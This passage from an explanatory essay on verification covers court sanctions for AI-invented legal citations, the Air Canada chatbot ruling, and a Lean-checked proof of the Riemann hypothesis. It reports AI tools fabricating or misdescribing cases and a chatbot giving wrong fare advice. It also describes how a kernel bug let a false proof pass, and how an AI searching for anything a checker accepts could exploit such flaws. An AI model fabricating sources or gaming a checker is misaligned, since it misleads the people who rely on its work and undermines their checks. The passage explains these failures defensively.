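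Other courts have reached much the same position:

- In *Ko v Li* (2025), an Ontario judge ordered a lawyer to explain why she should not be held in contempt after she relied on cases that did not exist. Ontario's rules already required lawyers to certify that the authorities in their written arguments were authentic.
- In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 and said that the lawyer responsible for a document must personally have read and verified every citation in it. It refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed the false citations either.
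- In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, including two who had not used the AI tool themselves. The judge thought that fines were no longer enough to deter people.
- In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeal court fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with invented quotations, and said that not knowing the risks of AI had ceased to be an excuse.

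None of these rulings bans AI. Blanchard and colleagues observe that courts treat false citations as a lawyer's failure to check, and don't excuse them as a tool's errors. The rulings also require a real check. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a case exists, but because an AI system can misdescribe a real case as easily as invent one, she also has to read it to see whether it supports her argument.

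It's hard to say how well the rules work, because nobody counts the false citations that lawyers catch before filing, and more lawyers now use AI. The rules haven't stopped the problem. Blanchard and colleagues report that by 14 May 2026 a public database listed 1,434 cases worldwide involving material invented by AI. The cost of the rules is easier to see, since someone has to pay for the hours lawyers spend reading cases, the great majority of which turn out to be fine.

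A customer is in a different position from a lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man had followed wrong advice from the airline's chatbot about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity and that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and saw no reason why the customer should have to check one part of the website against another. That seems right, because the airline could check the chatbot's advice once for everybody, while each customer would have to check it separately.

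### A proof that nobody has to take on trust

Each of these remedies still leaves someone relying on another person's care. In November 2026 mathematicians were able to avoid most of that reliance. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI system, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. It says the zeta function, which is closely connected with the primes, equals zero only at certain well-understood points and points on one particular line.

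At first people had to judge the claim by its author. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* cited Alpöge's part in other recent AI-assisted results as a reason to take the claim seriously. But his employer, Anthropic, had gone public the day before, so it had an obvious interest in good news. Within a day neither consideration mattered much, because Alpöge had published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

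A small program called a kernel checks each step and accepts it only if it follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions and theorems the kernel has already accepted. The author's reputation and the quality of the prose don't affect the result.

ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes the results that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, collected on a public page. All 175,187 parts of the code compiled without errors, and the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate rebuild on an isolated machine produced an identical proof file of more than 61.5 billion bytes. Dozens of other people rebuilt the library and got the same file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*. On 21 November, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified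 that the proof was correct.

### What people still have to read

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, explains that Lean can establish whether a statement has been proved, "but not whether it is the intended statement". If someone mistakenly defined the zeta function so that it never equalled zero, the Riemann hypothesis would be trivially true, and Lean's kernel would accept a very short proof of it. A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

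For the Riemann hypothesis this is quite manageable. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described Mathlib's definitions and its formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier. In Mathlib's version, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one.

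Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement, according to ASCII's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か 167年来の超難問、数学史を揺るがす可能性*. A mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true can read the statement and its definitions and let the kernel check the 17 million lines.

### What people still have to trust

People also have to trust the kernel, which is a program and can contain bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it, although it was invalid. Extracts from the developers' account, given by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, describe how Kiran Gopinathan traced the trick behind the disproof to a bug in the kernel and reported it on 28 July. The developers released a fix an hour later. Until then, anyone who knew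 the trick could have "proved" any statement.

The usual protection is to run several kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. An accountant and a partner check the accounts independently for the same reason. But this reasoning holds only if nobody is looking for a false proof that both kernels would accept. A separate kernel called nanoda didn't have the July bug, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both.

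An AI system that searches for anything a checker will accept might find such a combination without anyone intending it. The manual therefore groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to deceive, and recommends the strictest checks for them.

The Riemann proof passed checks of this kind. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the checkers included two kernels, con-leche and con-ron, that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The communities also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, so nothing hidden in the original code could interfere. The manual still lists a few assumptions, including that Lean's logic is sound and the checkers don't all share a bug. These assumptions are about a small set of tools that many people have examined, and none is about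 Alpöge or Claude.

Most people will never run the check, so they rely on those who did. Hardwig required that a chain in which each person relies on the next end with someone who has the evidence, and this one does. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can also run the check themselves.

The method requires a person or an AI system to write out every step in Lean, and checking a library this large takes a lot of computing. Two further runs of the official kernel were still going when ENTER.CO reported on the results. Passing the check also doesn't show why the theorem is true. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet. Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and he plans to write up the ideas in a form that people can follow.

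Few everyday questions can be stated as exactly as the Riemann hypothesis. Software could confirm that a client's invoices add up to the system's figure, so the accountant wouldn't have to rely on anyone's assurance. But before software could confirm that a director's trip to Lyon was a business expense, someone would have to define exactly what counts as business and find out what the director did there.
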